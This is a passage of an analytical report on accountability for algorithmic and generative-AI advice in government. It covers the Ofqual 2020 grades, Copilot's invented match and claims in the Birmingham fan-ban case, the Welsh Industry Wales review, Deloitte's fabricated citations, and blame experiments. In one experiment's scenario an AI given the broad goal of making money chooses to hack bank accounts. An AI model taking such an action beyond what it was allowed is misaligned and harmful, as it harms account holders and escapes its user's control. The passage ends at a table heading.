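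After the failure, officials left their posts before any minister did. Collier resigned on August 25. The next day the government announced that Jonathan Slater, the education department's top official, would leave early because Johnson wanted "fresh official leadership" there. Roger Taylor, Ofqual's chair, told a parliamentary committee in September that Ofqual had preferred holding exams with social distancing and that Williamson had chosen calculated grades. Taylor left at the end of the year. Williamson kept his job until September 2021 and received a knighthood six months later.

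### What Ofqual checked and what it missed

No outside body had the job of approving the model before Ofqual used it. On August 12 the Office for Statistics Regulation (2020), which oversees official statistics, said that it did not regulate how public bodies used models in their operations. Two days later the Royal Statistical Society (2020) formally asked that office for a review. The society had offered Ofqual two independent experts in the spring, but the experts declined to sign a confidentiality agreement that they thought would stop them from commenting on the method for years.

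The Office for Statistics Regulation's review, *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (March 2021), covered all four nations of the United Kingdom. It credits the exam regulators with honesty, clear instructions to schools about data, and extensive analysis of the results. They also checked whether gaps between rich and poor pupils would widen, and found that overall they did not. But the regulators did not publish full details of their methods before results day, and there was limited agreement among statisticians that the methods were sound.

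Ofqual had tested its method on the 2019 results. It had no teachers' rankings for that year, so it ranked pupils by their actual exam marks. The test therefore could not show how much harm mistaken rankings would do. Even with perfect rankings, the model gave a large minority of pupils a different grade from the one they had earned.

The regulators' worst omission was hardly looking at individual results before releasing them, relying instead on appeals to deal with the odd cases. The Office for Statistics Regulation thought it predictable that journalists would find pupils whose grades were far below their teachers' assessments. In England, a list of A-level results two or more grades below those assessments would have had roughly 25,000 entries. That is a lot to review in a few days, but schools could have started on it, and ministers would have seen from its length alone what was coming.

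More checking would have made the grades fairer and might have led ministers to change course sooner. Ministers would still have had to decide whether to put consistency between years ahead of fairness to individual pupils. Analysts can estimate how many pupils each choice would hurt, but making that choice is a minister's job.

The Office for Statistics Regulation came close to making this point when it recommended separating the roles of a model's commissioner, "typically a Minister", and its developers. It did not apply the distinction to Williamson because it had decided not to judge anyone's performance. In January 2021 he announced that the government would "put our trust in teachers rather than algorithms", which blamed only the algorithm although the previous year's policy had other faults.

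Macpherson's rule would not have solved this problem either. It requires a named owner to vouch for the model, its checks and the way officials use its results. In 2020 the person closest to that role was Collier, who resigned. Williamson was the named owner of the policy because he had signed the direction, but Johnson, who had the power to remove him, had defended the same grades. Parliament questioned Williamson but did not make him leave.

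### The Aqua Book on AI

The current edition of the guide, the Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025), divides the roles more clearly. The commissioner asks for the analysis, agrees to the approach and accepts the result as fit for purpose. The analyst does the work, an independent assurer checks it, and an approver confirms that the checks were good enough. A committee may fill any of these roles, but one individual must be accountable for each. When a department commissions work from another public body, the department remains accountable for meeting the book's requirements. Under that rule, the education department would have had to answer for the checks on Ofqual's model, although it could have disputed this on the grounds that Ofqual was formally independent.

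The Government Actuary's Department's *How we wrote the AQuA book* (2025) lists among the book's main additions "black box" models, whose inner workings people cannot see or easily explain. The book puts most AI in this category and relies more heavily on experts to test the outputs of such models. Analysts should also plan automatic checks for unexpected behavior and compare generative AI's answers with known correct ones. They should keep testing a system after its launch, because its performance can decline as conditions diverge from its training data. The approver must sign off that the team has addressed all the risks and ethical concerns.

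Much of this is advisory. The Government Analysis Function uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations that a department can decline with an explanation. Most of the AI-specific steps are ones that analysts "should consider" or "may" take. These steps are also better suited to a system like Ofqual's, built for one purpose and testable on past cases, than to a chatbot that an official asks new questions every day.

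Two general requirements are stricter. All analysis "shall be assured", and whoever checks it must be independent of whoever did it. The book's definition of analysis includes interpreting information for use in a decision. Read literally, the requirements mean that if an official has a chatbot summarize the evidence for a minister, someone else must check the summary.

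## Generative AI in three pieces of official advice, 2025 to 2026

In 2025 three public bodies received advice prepared partly with generative AI. Police in Birmingham used Microsoft Copilot while making the case for banning an Israeli football club's fans from a match. Welsh officials used it to analyze interviews for a review that recommended closing a government-owned company. In Australia, the consulting firm Deloitte used AI to format references and summarize a court case for a report on welfare penalties, and some of the works cited in the report do not exist.

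AI probably did not decide the outcome in any of these cases. People mostly used it to supply material for a case they were already making, though the order of events in Birmingham leaves some doubt. They also kept quiet about it, whereas the publishers of *The Limits to Growth* had advertised their computer and Song Jian had demonstrated his. The public learned about the 2025 uses of AI from journalists and official inquiries.

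Chatbots such as Copilot write by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, based on patterns in their training text and on any web pages they retrieve. A false sentence can therefore be as fluent and specific as a true one. People call this kind of error a hallucination. Critics of DRI's oil model could ask for the elasticity and change it. The closest equivalent for a chatbot is the user's exact question and the full reply, but the user may not have kept them.

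### The match that never took place

Aston Villa were due to play Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham on November 6, 2025. On October 16 the city's safety advisory group, where the council, the police and other bodies discuss the risks of an event, decided that no Maccabi fans should attend. The prime minister, Keir Starmer, called it "the wrong decision" the same day.

The police had real reasons to worry. In early September they received intelligence that some local people were urging others to "arm themselves" before the match. At first, West Midlands Police still planned for away fans to attend. The force changed its position after an officer held a video call on October 1 with Dutch commanders, who had dealt with violence around a Maccabi match in Amsterdam in November 2024. Nobody recorded the call. The officer turned his handwritten notes into an email and then threw the notes away.

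Two inquiries later reconstructed what the police told the safety group. MPs on the Home Affairs Committee published their findings in *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), and Andy Cooke, then the chief inspector of constabulary, reported his in a letter to the home secretary. The table combines their accounts.

| Date in 2025 | What the police gave the safety group | Known AI material |
|---|---|---|
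| October 7 | A spoken briefing on the risks | None |
| October 8 | A letter recommending a review of whether away fans should attend | None |
| October 10 | A letter explaining why the police wanted no away fans | Some claims about Amsterdam |
| October 16 | A second spoken briefing, after which the group agreed to the ban | None |
| October 24 | A written report for a fresh review of the ban | The nonexistent match and some claims about Amsterdam |

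The group's chair had asked for a "slightly more clear rationale" because people had challenged the police's proposal, and the October 10 letter answered that request. The chair also asked for the longer report, after the ban caused a public row. The police did not put all of the report's contents through their own intelligence unit, and the officer in charge of intelligence for the match had no part in preparing it.

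Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, compared the report with Dutch records and interviewed the Dutch commanders.

| Claim in the police report | What Cooke found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi last played in Britain against West Ham, on November 9, 2023 | The match never took place |
| The Dutch deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch commanders said 1,200 |
| 500 to 600 fans targeted Muslim communities | Some fans targeted individuals, but not residential areas |
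| Fans threw members of the public into the river | Someone threw one Maccabi fan into a canal |
| Fans seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | Official reports mention one assault on one driver |
| Several police officers suffered injuries | One officer suffered hearing loss |

The match was the detail most clearly traceable to Copilot. West Ham played a European match that evening, but against Olympiacos of Greece, so looking up the result would have quickly exposed the mistake.

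MPs also saw confidential evidence that some of the main claims about Amsterdam came from a Copilot query. They did not publish the query or say which claims it had produced. Copilot cannot have caused every error in the report. Craig Guildford, the chief constable, admitted that the figure of 5,000 officers was a "professional assumption", and the Dutch commanders remembered mentioning that number when discussing a match in Paris.

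### Whether Copilot affected the ban

The reference to the nonexistent match cannot have caused the ban, because it first appeared in a report for a meeting eight days after the decision. That meeting could in theory have reversed the ban, but Maccabi had announced on October 20 that it would not take tickets for its fans even if the ban was lifted.

The claims about Amsterdam are harder to dismiss. The October 10 letter reached the chair six days before the decision, when members of the group had doubts. The police called the violence in Amsterdam the "tipping point" in their thinking. Their spoken briefing on October 16 did not repeat the letter's errors, but Cooke thought the commanders would have had them in mind when they recommended the ban.

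Even so, the police had made up their minds before they sent the letter. On October 9 the chair was already questioning their preference for no away fans, and the day before, the national football policing unit had told the Home Office that it expected a ban. Copilot's output most likely strengthened a recommendation the police would have made anyway, and it may have made that recommendation harder for the group to resist.

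Cooke blamed "confirmation bias", the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes and to accept it too easily. He thought it had affected both what the police told the group and how strongly they said it. This explains the errors better than the software does, because a commander who already saw Maccabi's fans as dangerous had little reason to question a report that they had thrown people into a river. The MPs agreed and went a little further, concluding that the police had selected evidence "partially in order to justify the ban". Neither inquiry found that antisemitism had motivated the police, although the MPs could not rule out local political pressure.

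The MPs also criticized the safety group for accepting the recommendation on so little evidence that it had to ask for more afterward, which gave the police a chance to "further harden their evidence". Its members could have compared the claims about Amsterdam with a published Dutch inspectorate report.

### The denials and what followed

The inaccuracies came out because somebody leaked the written report. In late November The Sunday Times asked the Dutch police about it, and the police did not recognize some of its claims about Amsterdam.

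On December 1 Guildford told the MPs that the West Ham match had come from "social media scraping", and denied that it had come from an AI search. On January 6, 2026, he told them that his force did not use AI and that the source was a Google search. He said much the same to Cooke's inspectors, but another person at the force told them that the match came from Copilot and called it "an AI hallucination". Guildford wrote to the MPs on January 12 to correct his evidence.

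The Home Affairs Committee accepted that Guildford had not meant to mislead it. Whoever used Copilot did so without authorization, and senior officers did not know about it at first. But others in the force had learned of it by January 6, and Guildford had had five weeks since the MPs first asked him about AI. The committee accused him of "a remarkable lack of professional curiosity".

His defense is plausible, and it shows how undeclared use of AI weakens accountability. Parliament can make a chief constable explain a report, but he cannot say where its contents came from if his staff do not tell him. Simon Foster, the elected commissioner whose job was to hold Guildford to account, did not find out either. On December 1 Foster told the MPs he was satisfied with the chief constable's confidence in the intelligence. At the same session he quoted at length from the Dutch inspectorate's report,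 which contradicted that intelligence.

Guildford retired later in January. The police watchdog, the Independent Office for Police Conduct, opened an investigation. By September, it covered possible gross misconduct by Guildford and three other officers and staff. Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026) reports that West Midlands Police has banned the use of AI in similar intelligence work.

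The same article describes the inspectorate's final report, published in September 2026 under a new chief inspector, Michelle Skeer. Its recommendations on AI include these:

- The College of Policing, which sets professional standards, should update its guidance on intelligence to cover AI.
- Chief constables should have robust checks on any intelligence or risk assessment that staff prepare with AI.
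- New guidance, due by the end of 2026, should tell members of safety groups to declare their use of AI and have a person verify whatever it produces.

Verification would have caught the error about the West Ham match. A duty to declare AI use is weaker protection against someone already using it without permission, but it would have given the safety group a reason to ask. Neither measure would have caught the mistake about the 5,000 officers if the police checked only AI material, because a person made that mistake. The police needed to check all their important claims, whatever the source.

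### "A review to close Industry Wales"

Industry Wales, a small company owned by the Welsh Government, advised ministers on manufacturing and oversaw four industry forums, for car making, aerospace, technology and cutting industrial emissions. On October 2, 2025, Rebecca Evans, the minister responsible for the economy, announced that the government would dissolve the company. In her written statement, Evans (2025) accepted the findings of an official review "in full" but did not mention that officials had used AI in the review.

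In March 2026, the company's chief executive, Jenifer Baxter, described the review to the *Public Accounts and Public Administration Committee* (2026) of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament. She had first understood that the review would look at how to restructure the company, but the official running it then called it "a review to close Industry Wales". When she asked her usual government contact about this, she was told that the official should not have said it.

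The government described the purpose differently. Evans said the aim was to make sure ministers could get the best information and advice from the industries concerned. The review did consider five options, including keeping the company.

Baxter's account of the remark rests on her word, and she had reason to be angry because she was losing her organization. Other parts of her evidence fit her account. She said the government repeatedly delayed her attempts to appoint new directors from September 2024, four months before it told her about the review. She and the company's chair, Keith Ridgway, had no chance to discuss the findings, and learned in August 2025 that the company would close. These facts are also consistent with officials having an open mind but communicating badly. Andrew Slade, the senior official in charge, told the Senedd committee in February that the government could have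 handled parts of the closure "a bit differently".

### What Copilot did in the Welsh review

The Welsh Government (2026) released the review in April, after a freedom of information request. Officials had interviewed 28 people, including the heads of the company and its forums, government colleagues, and a sample of businesses. They wrote that they had used Copilot "to analyse the collated interview responses and present the key findings". They had then checked the quality and made minor corrections, but no material changes.

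A government spokesman gave a narrower account after the Senedd committee criticized the use of AI. The Morning Star's *Senedd report criticises use of AI in government decision* (2026) reports that he said Copilot had only transcribed the interviews and handled "analysing and grouping comments into common themes". He said officials had done the detailed analysis, assessed the options and prepared the review.

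The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because grouping comments into themes is a large part of analyzing interviews. Suppose that 20 of the 28 interviewees want the company to have clearer goals, and two complain about a conflict of interest. If each theme gets one paragraph, a minister cannot tell which concern was more common. The summary of themes in the released review has this problem, because it uses phrases such as "many interviewees" but never gives the number of people who raised a point. Adam Price, a member of the Senedd committee, worried that Copilot might also have given too much weight to the loudest voices. Nobody outside the government can check this without the transcripts, and officials had promised the interviewees anonymity.

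Officials also claimed too much for the method. After explaining that Copilot analyzed the interviews, they wrote, "As such, the key findings are a true and accurate reflection" of what people had said, but using Copilot does not show that the findings are accurate. The summary mentions an "Empower Camry event", probably a mistake for Cymru, the Welsh name for Wales. One sentence that is supposed to report what people said in interviews begins "The document suggests". These minor slips suggest that nobody read the summary very carefully.

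Ridgway told the committee that he was "alarmed" to learn about Copilot. He thought officials should have taken the findings to his board, whose members knew the industry and could have challenged them. That would have been a better check than the review team's minor corrections, although the board was not neutral about its own closure.

### A summary that pointed toward reform

Copilot's summary lists 11 groups of suggested improvements, such as planning events together and putting measurable targets in funding letters, but does not recommend closing Industry Wales. All the suggestions depend on the company or its forums continuing. In the main text, officials reported "space and demand for a bespoke body" to represent Welsh industry.

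Officials nevertheless recommended, "on balance", dissolving the company and turning to existing groups such as Make UK, which represents manufacturers across the country. Ridgway said that Make UK had only one person in Wales and did not want the job. Officials also warned in the review that closure could leave ministers without advice focused on Wales. They expected savings but gave no estimate. Their second choice was to reform the company and briefly extend its funding, so that the government elected in May 2026 could decide.

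There were good arguments for closure. Many interviewees said they would not rely on the company's market intelligence. The government was spending £1.2 million a year on the company and its forums, and could not show what it was getting for the money. One forum's list of what it would deliver in return for its funding contained only the words "No Deliverables". Separately, the auditor general had declined to give any opinion on the company's 2023–24 accounts. According to the Caerphilly Observer, he had too little evidence for more than £1 million of its assets.

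AI did not change the outcome, and if Evans had followed only Copilot's themes, she would probably have chosen reform. But using AI made the evidence behind the recommendation look complete and impartial. Baxter thought the government would have done better to announce the closure without a review, because the review "adds confusion to the decision".

All of the company's staff except Baxter were due to leave by the end of March 2026, and two of the four forums had announced that they would close. Evans and her officials had to explain the closure, but the job losses were at Industry Wales and its forums. The Senedd committee made its criticism at the end of its term, and its chair, Mark Isherwood, said that stronger governance and transparency should be a priority for the next Senedd.

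### The books that did not exist

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework is a set of rules, run largely by computer, for penalizing unemployed people who miss appointments or fail to meet other conditions of their benefits. In December 2024 the employment department hired Deloitte to assess whether the system was working as intended. Deloitte delivered its final report in July 2025, for a fee of about A$440,000.

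Christopher Rudge, a welfare law researcher at the University of Sydney, read the report and noticed works he did not recognize. He took his concerns to a journalist, who contacted the department on August 22. The emails and letters that followed are in the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Documents released under FOI*. They list these errors, among others:

- Deloitte cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford that she never wrote. One of them appeared on five different pages.
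- It cited a 2012 law journal article by Carolyn Adams that does not appear to exist.
- It gave the wrong title for a real article by Terry Carney, and used it to support a principle of software design. Carney had actually argued against imposing too many conditions on people who receive benefits.

Deloitte had also made mistakes in its account of Amato, a 2019 court case about unlawful debts from an earlier automated welfare system, and included a quotation that the judge never wrote. The invented quotation was especially bad because Deloitte's job was to tell the government whether another automated system was treating people properly.

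The department could have found these errors cheaply. If a share f of the references are false, the chance that a random sample of n references includes at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If one reference in ten is false, looking up 10 of them gives a 65 percent chance of finding at least one false one, and looking up 20 gives an 88 percent chance. A junior official could do this in an afternoon. Carney's article is real, so this check would not catch its misuse unless the official also read it.

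### Approved and undeclared AI

The department had agreed that Deloitte could use specific AI tools to help analyze the system's computer code. Without telling the department, Deloitte had also used generative AI to summarize the Amato case and to complete and format citations.

Deloitte apologized at once for the errors, but described them as badly transcribed references. On September 2 it told the finance department that AI had probably contributed to them, and that the employment department already knew the cause. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the employment department, replied on September 8 that her department had "at no point" been told this. She asked Deloitte to correct its statement and to repay the last installment of its fee, A$97,587. Deloitte agreed to the refund, a little over a fifth of the total fee.

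Deloitte sent a corrected report on September 26. It had replaced the false references, rewritten the summary of the court case and added a note about AI. But Deloitte said in its covering letter that the note covered only the approved analysis of computer code. That analysis had not caused the errors. In Deloitte's *Apology* (2025), the firm's Australian chief executive, Joanne Gorton, accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

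Deloitte said that none of this affected its findings or recommendations. If so, AI did not change its advice. The claim is believable for the technical findings, which came from studying the system itself. Deloitte had reported defects in the system and had trouble tracing its rules back to the law, so it was not simply telling the department what it wanted to hear. But if Deloitte could remove a dozen sources without changing any conclusion, its conclusions were not based on those sources, which made the report look more scholarly than it was.

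In November 2025 a local news site found false citations in a health workforce plan that Deloitte had written for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador. Deloitte said it had used AI for a small number of the citations, and again stood by its recommendations.

In Australia, Deloitte bore the penalties, losing money and some of its reputation. The department had accepted and published the report without noticing the errors, but in its published letters it attributes the failure entirely to Deloitte.

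### Hidden and declared uses

Governments once gained authority by showing that they had a computer, because few others did. Anyone can now use Copilot, and most people know that it makes mistakes, so a police force gains little by citing it. A chatbot also produces ordinary sentences, which an officer can paste into a report as his own. The authority in these three cases came instead from the police's standing as experts on public safety, the 28 interviews, and Deloitte's name and footnotes.

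The Welsh review is a partial exception. In a confidential paper for ministers, though not in public, the reviewers cited Copilot as a guarantee of accuracy, much as officials had once cited computers.

Secrecy also delays criticism. The Sussex group could criticize World3 within a year because its creators had said what it was and supplied the documentation. In Birmingham and Canberra, outsiders discovered the use of AI only because it made errors they could check. These cases are therefore weak evidence of how often AI misleads officials, since nobody investigates an undeclared summary that happens to be right.

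The Welsh Government has been much more open about other uses of the same software. In a published case study, it describes a trial of Copilot among its staff as a model for other public bodies (Welsh Government, 2026). The government involved trade unions from the start, and users reported that they got more done and liked their jobs better. But the trial covered office work and the benefits were self-reported, so it does not show whether Copilot can reliably summarize evidence for a minister.

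A Scottish trial in 2025 is a better test. The UK government announced in May that the Scottish Government had used Consult, a UK government AI tool, on more than 2,000 responses to a public consultation about cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. Consult proposed themes, officials corrected them, and Consult then sorted the responses. Officials also went through the responses themselves, and their ranking of the themes was almost the same as the tool's. The task was very similar to the one in Wales, but with about 70 times as many responses. Doing the work twice saves no time, but a department could do it for the first few consultations and then check only a sample. The Welsh officials had only 28 interviews and could have checked them all.

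## Experiments on blame when a machine advises

Boris Johnson blamed the 2020 exam grades on a "mutant algorithm". Researchers have tested whether such excuses work, mostly by describing a bad decision to members of the public, varying who or what gave the advice, and asking whom they blame. American and Dutch respondents mostly did not accept reliance on a machine as an excuse for officials, but Chinese respondents partly did.

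Officials may still expect an algorithm's advice to protect them from blame. A judge who expects this may follow the advice against her own judgment, even if the public would blame her just as much. Studies of public blame therefore cannot show how officials behave, and researchers have studied officials and managers separately.

### A judge, an algorithm and a fatal crash

Ozer and colleagues asked Americans about a judge who gives probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then kills a pedestrian. In some versions the judge decides alone, and in others an algorithm, a probation officer or both have recommended either probation or prison.

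On a blame scale converted to run from 0 to 100, the 923 and 1,842 respondents in the first two samples gave a judge who had followed the algorithm 9 points more than one who had decided alone, and a judge who had overruled it 6 points more. Chance could explain the gap between following and overruling, and blame did not clearly depend on whether the advice came from the algorithm or the probation officer. In a later survey of 1,423 people, chance could also explain the extra blame for taking advice. The safest conclusion is that the algorithm did not protect the judge from blame.

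Some respondents thought that a judge who followed the algorithm had given up part of the job. One wrote of judges that "they hold the office". Ozer and colleagues estimated that this view accounted for about two thirds of the extra blame, but warned that the estimate was fragile.

When the judge overruled the algorithm, people who trusted experts most blamed the judge about 33 percent more than people who trusted experts least.

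### Public bodies in the Netherlands and China

*Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* (Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,483 people in the Netherlands. Respondents held public bodies just as responsible for discrimination by an algorithm as for discrimination by staff. But they held a public body less responsible when an outside supplier had developed the algorithm than when it had developed its own. An agency that wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to buy an algorithm rather than develop one, which fits Hood's idea that officials protect themselves by rearranging who is responsible.

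*The effects of artificial intelligence and victims' deservingness information* (Tao, Wan and Wen, 2025) found the opposite of the main Dutch result. The 1,098 Chinese citizens in the study blamed government authorities less for administrative errors when AI had made the decision or helped with it.

Companies may get some protection too. According to *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Outrage than Human Discrimination*, people are less angry when an algorithm discriminates than when a person does, and are less likely to find the company legally liable.

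### Punishing people with real money

Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, had people pay to punish others, whereas expressing blame in a survey is free. Participants chose between keeping 100 points for themselves and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a carbon-offset charity. Some first read advice from a person or from GPT-4. Then 633 Americans decided how much to punish the participants. They could spend up to 20 points of their own money on each punishment, and every point spent took three from the participant.

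| Advice before a selfish choice | Points spent, human advisor | Points spent, AI advisor |
|---|---|---|
| "Be selfish" | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| "Be generous" | 6.21 | 6.03 |

Evaluators spent an average of 5.41 points on punishment when the selfish person had received no advice. Selfish advice therefore reduced the punishment by about a fifth, whether it came from a person or an AI. When Leib and colleagues asked who was responsible, evaluators held a human advisor slightly more responsible than an AI, but this did not affect how much they spent on punishment.

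A smaller experiment did find an advantage to using a machine. In *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021), 149 people at a German university solved puzzles that determined someone else's pay. They could submit their own answers or hand the task to another participant or to an equally accurate machine. The person whose pay was at stake could then reward or punish them. After a failure, people who had used the machine received 4.4 units more than people who had relied on their own work. Those who had handed the task to another participant received only 1 unit more, a difference that chance could explain.

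The machine's advantage was 44 euro cents and barely statistically significant. It was also one of four such comparisons, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

### Blame that the machine cannot bear

If people blame an AI system for harm, they have to shift that blame elsewhere for someone to answer for it. To study where they shift it, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 American mock jurors to divide fault in accidents involving generative AI, such as a voice-cloning scam and the deletion of a company's data. Of those who passed the attention checks, 36 percent assigned some fault to the AI itself in at least one case. The researchers then told the jurors that an AI cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

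The table uses a case about a leaked manuscript. Three jurors gave the same first answer, but each responded differently when they could no longer blame the AI.

| | Victim | Company that deployed the AI | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One juror gives the AI's share to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% | |
| Another raises every share in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | |
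| A third moves blame away from the company | 25% | 30% | 45% | |

In 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI, the user or the victim ended up with more fault. But that count includes judgments in which the juror only raised every share in proportion, and calling those unfair assumes that the company should answer for everything its AI does. Nguyen and colleagues also counted the judgments that raised the user's or victim's share more than proportionally, as the third juror's did, and found 26 out of 95.

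In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a related danger, that the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame when it fails, even if he had little control over it. She called this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Suppose a benefits officer has to approve 240 AI recommendations in an eight-hour day, or one every two minutes. If one of them wrongly cuts off a family's income, her name is on the decision, although her managers chose the system and set the pace. Senior officials can then make her the scapegoat, whereas critics usually worry that officials will blame the machine.

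The mock jurors' results support this only modestly, because the users in the scenarios were not working under a manager's orders. Control did affect blame in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026). About 160 people in Britain and the United States read about an AI system that steals from bank accounts and rated each party's blame from 0 to 100.

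| What the user asked for | Blame for user | Blame for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Make money by hacking bank accounts | 87 | 47 |
| Make money (the AI chooses hacking) | 50 | 74 |

The user gets less blame partly because he no longer orders a crime. But the result still suggests that an officer who tells a chatbot exactly what to write will get most of the blame for the text. An agency that gives an AI system a broad goal and lets it choose the method may get less blame, even though it was less careful.

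### Why the results differ

The Dutch and Chinese surveys differed in subject as well as country. One was about discrimination and the other about administrative errors, so nobody can say how much of the contrast comes from national attitudes to government or technology.

The decision-maker's duties probably explain more of the difference between the American experiments. Ozer and colleagues described a judge, whose job is to use her own judgment, and neither human nor machine advice protected her from blame. Leib and colleagues studied private individuals dividing a few pounds, and both kinds of advice protected them a little. In both experiments, AI advice had about the same effect as human advice, which suggests that an algorithm would not give a minister a better excuse than a civil servant would.

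How researchers ask about blame can also affect the answer. Ozer and colleagues had people rate the judge and the algorithm separately, and many blamed the algorithm without blaming the judge any less. The mock jurors had to make their percentages add up to 100, so any fault they assigned to the AI reduced someone else's share. A real inquiry can criticize everyone involved, while a court dividing damages works more like the mock jury.

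Of the two experiments that used real money, one found that machines gave extra protection from blame and the other did not. The sums were also tiny compared with the value of a career. The participants in these experiments are often not the people an official needs to persuade. After the exam grades failed, Gavin Williamson's job depended on Johnson, and in such a case an official may need to convince only one superior that the machine was at fault.

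### Do officials act as if a recommendation protects them?

Ozer and colleagues quote the legal scholar Harry Surden, who expects judges to follow algorithms out of caution. If a judge releases someone with a high risk score who then commits a crime, critics can cite the score against her, whereas a judge who follows the score can use it to defend her decision.

The best test comes from Kentucky, where judges decide whether defendants must put up money to leave jail before trial. The risk tool they used in 2011, described in *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), added points for facts such as a previous failure to appear in court. Scores up to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 or more high. Judges saw the risk level but not the exact score. In June 2011 the legislature recommended that judges not require money from low- and moderate-risk defendants, but it did not change the scoring.

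*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studies a law that introduced a recommendation of leniency for defendants with 13 points on a risk score but not for those with 14, who are about as risky. Albright compared how judges treated defendants on either side of this cutoff before and after the change. The law also told judges to consider risk levels, which some had been ignoring. After accounting for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in borderline cases.

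Albright's explanation is that the recommendation made mistakes less damaging for judges. The data fit this, but Albright did not measure blame or ask the judges about their motives. Some may simply have respected the legislature's wishes. In the interview with McKay, Albright said the legislature could now take some of the blame for a lenient choice. If so, judges were shifting blame to elected politicians, and the study is weaker evidence about whether they would shift it to software.

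The recommendations may also have had less effect than the estimate suggests. The American Constitution Society (2018) found that reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates, and that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the tools. Both findings can be true, because a judge who stops requiring bail money from someone who would have paid it does not reduce the jail population.

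Elections offer another test, because judges facing reelection have more to lose from a visible mistake. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before the vote, these judges were much more likely to follow an algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterward, and the rate at which defendants misbehaved before trial changed little. The judges may have wanted the algorithm as protection from blame, but they may also have wanted to look tough. A judge who detains someone unnecessarily rarely gets blamed, because nobody can see what the defendant would have done if released.

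An experiment by Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch, in *Managerial advice-taking*, separates the motives more clearly. They asked 143 managers from Germany, Austria and Switzerland to forecast sales of walking aids. Each manager received a deliberately poor forecast from a human expert or an AI and could change it. Managers whose forecast missed by more than 10 percent had to write a justification to their board, but some were told they could skip this if they kept the advisor's forecast unchanged.

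| Advisor | Average change when managers had to justify large errors | Average change when keeping the forecast excused them |
|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 5.05% | 2.76% |
| AI | 5.18% | 5.99% |

Managers stayed closer to the human expert's bad forecast when they could use it as an excuse, and their own forecasts became less accurate. They did not do this with the AI's forecast, although it could have served as the same excuse. Aschauer and colleagues think managers doubt that their superiors would accept an algorithm as responsible. Each group had only 23 to 44 managers, and the difference between the human and AI results narrowly missed statistical significance. Managers who felt more comfortable interacting with the AI changed its forecast less, so a chatbot that converses easily might be a more tempting excuse than the forecasting program in this experiment.

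The German puzzle-solvers also handed the task to machines no more often than to people, even though those who used a machine fared better after a failure. Together, these studies show that people do use advice to protect themselves, but there is little evidence yet that they prefer a machine for this.

### Do human reviewers catch a machine's mistakes?

People also follow machines because checking is hard. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers had made up the suggestions. They made the first ten correct to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 wrong.

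| Radiologist's experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong. Training in AI does not remove the problem either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomized trial with 44 AI-trained doctors, flawed chatbot advice reduced diagnostic accuracy by 14 percentage points.

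The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by AI. They corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra work, and when they had a more favorable view of AI. The order may also matter, since Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that doctors deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgment. An official who reads a chatbot's summary before the evidence is in the same position.

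Civil servants do not always trust machines more than people. In *Human-AI interactions in public sector decision making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found that people followed an algorithm's advice no more than a human expert's. People were more likely to follow advice that matched stereotypes about a group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The researchers did not find this stereotype effect among 1,345 civil servants tested shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm. They suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert, but they cannot tell how long that would last.

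Reviewers can also overrule a machine that is right. If an AI system is wrong in a share w of cases, and a reviewer corrects a share c of its errors but spoils a share s of its correct answers, the final error rate is:

w × (1 − c) + (1 − w) × s

Suppose the reviewer corrects half of the errors and spoils 5 percent of the correct answers.

| AI's error rate | Error rate after human review |
|---|---|
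| 20% | 14% |
| 10% | 9.5% |
| 5% | 7.25% |

A reviewer who reduces a poor system's errors adds errors to a good one. This may be why researchers found, as Medical Economics reports, that adding a human checker lowered performance on tasks where AI alone had beaten people. But the calculation gives every mistake equal weight, and a reviewer who catches the few that would ruin someone's life may be worth having even if the total number of mistakes rises.

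These experiments probably differ from everyday government work in important ways. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most empirical research on human oversight uses artificial checking tasks in controlled settings. Participants have a definite answer to check and usually know that checking is their job. The Birmingham commanders who passed on the claim about a nonexistent West Ham match did not even know that a chatbot had supplied it.

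## Which safeguards kept people answerable

The table compares the cases by what the model did, which safeguards existed at the time, and who had to answer for the result.

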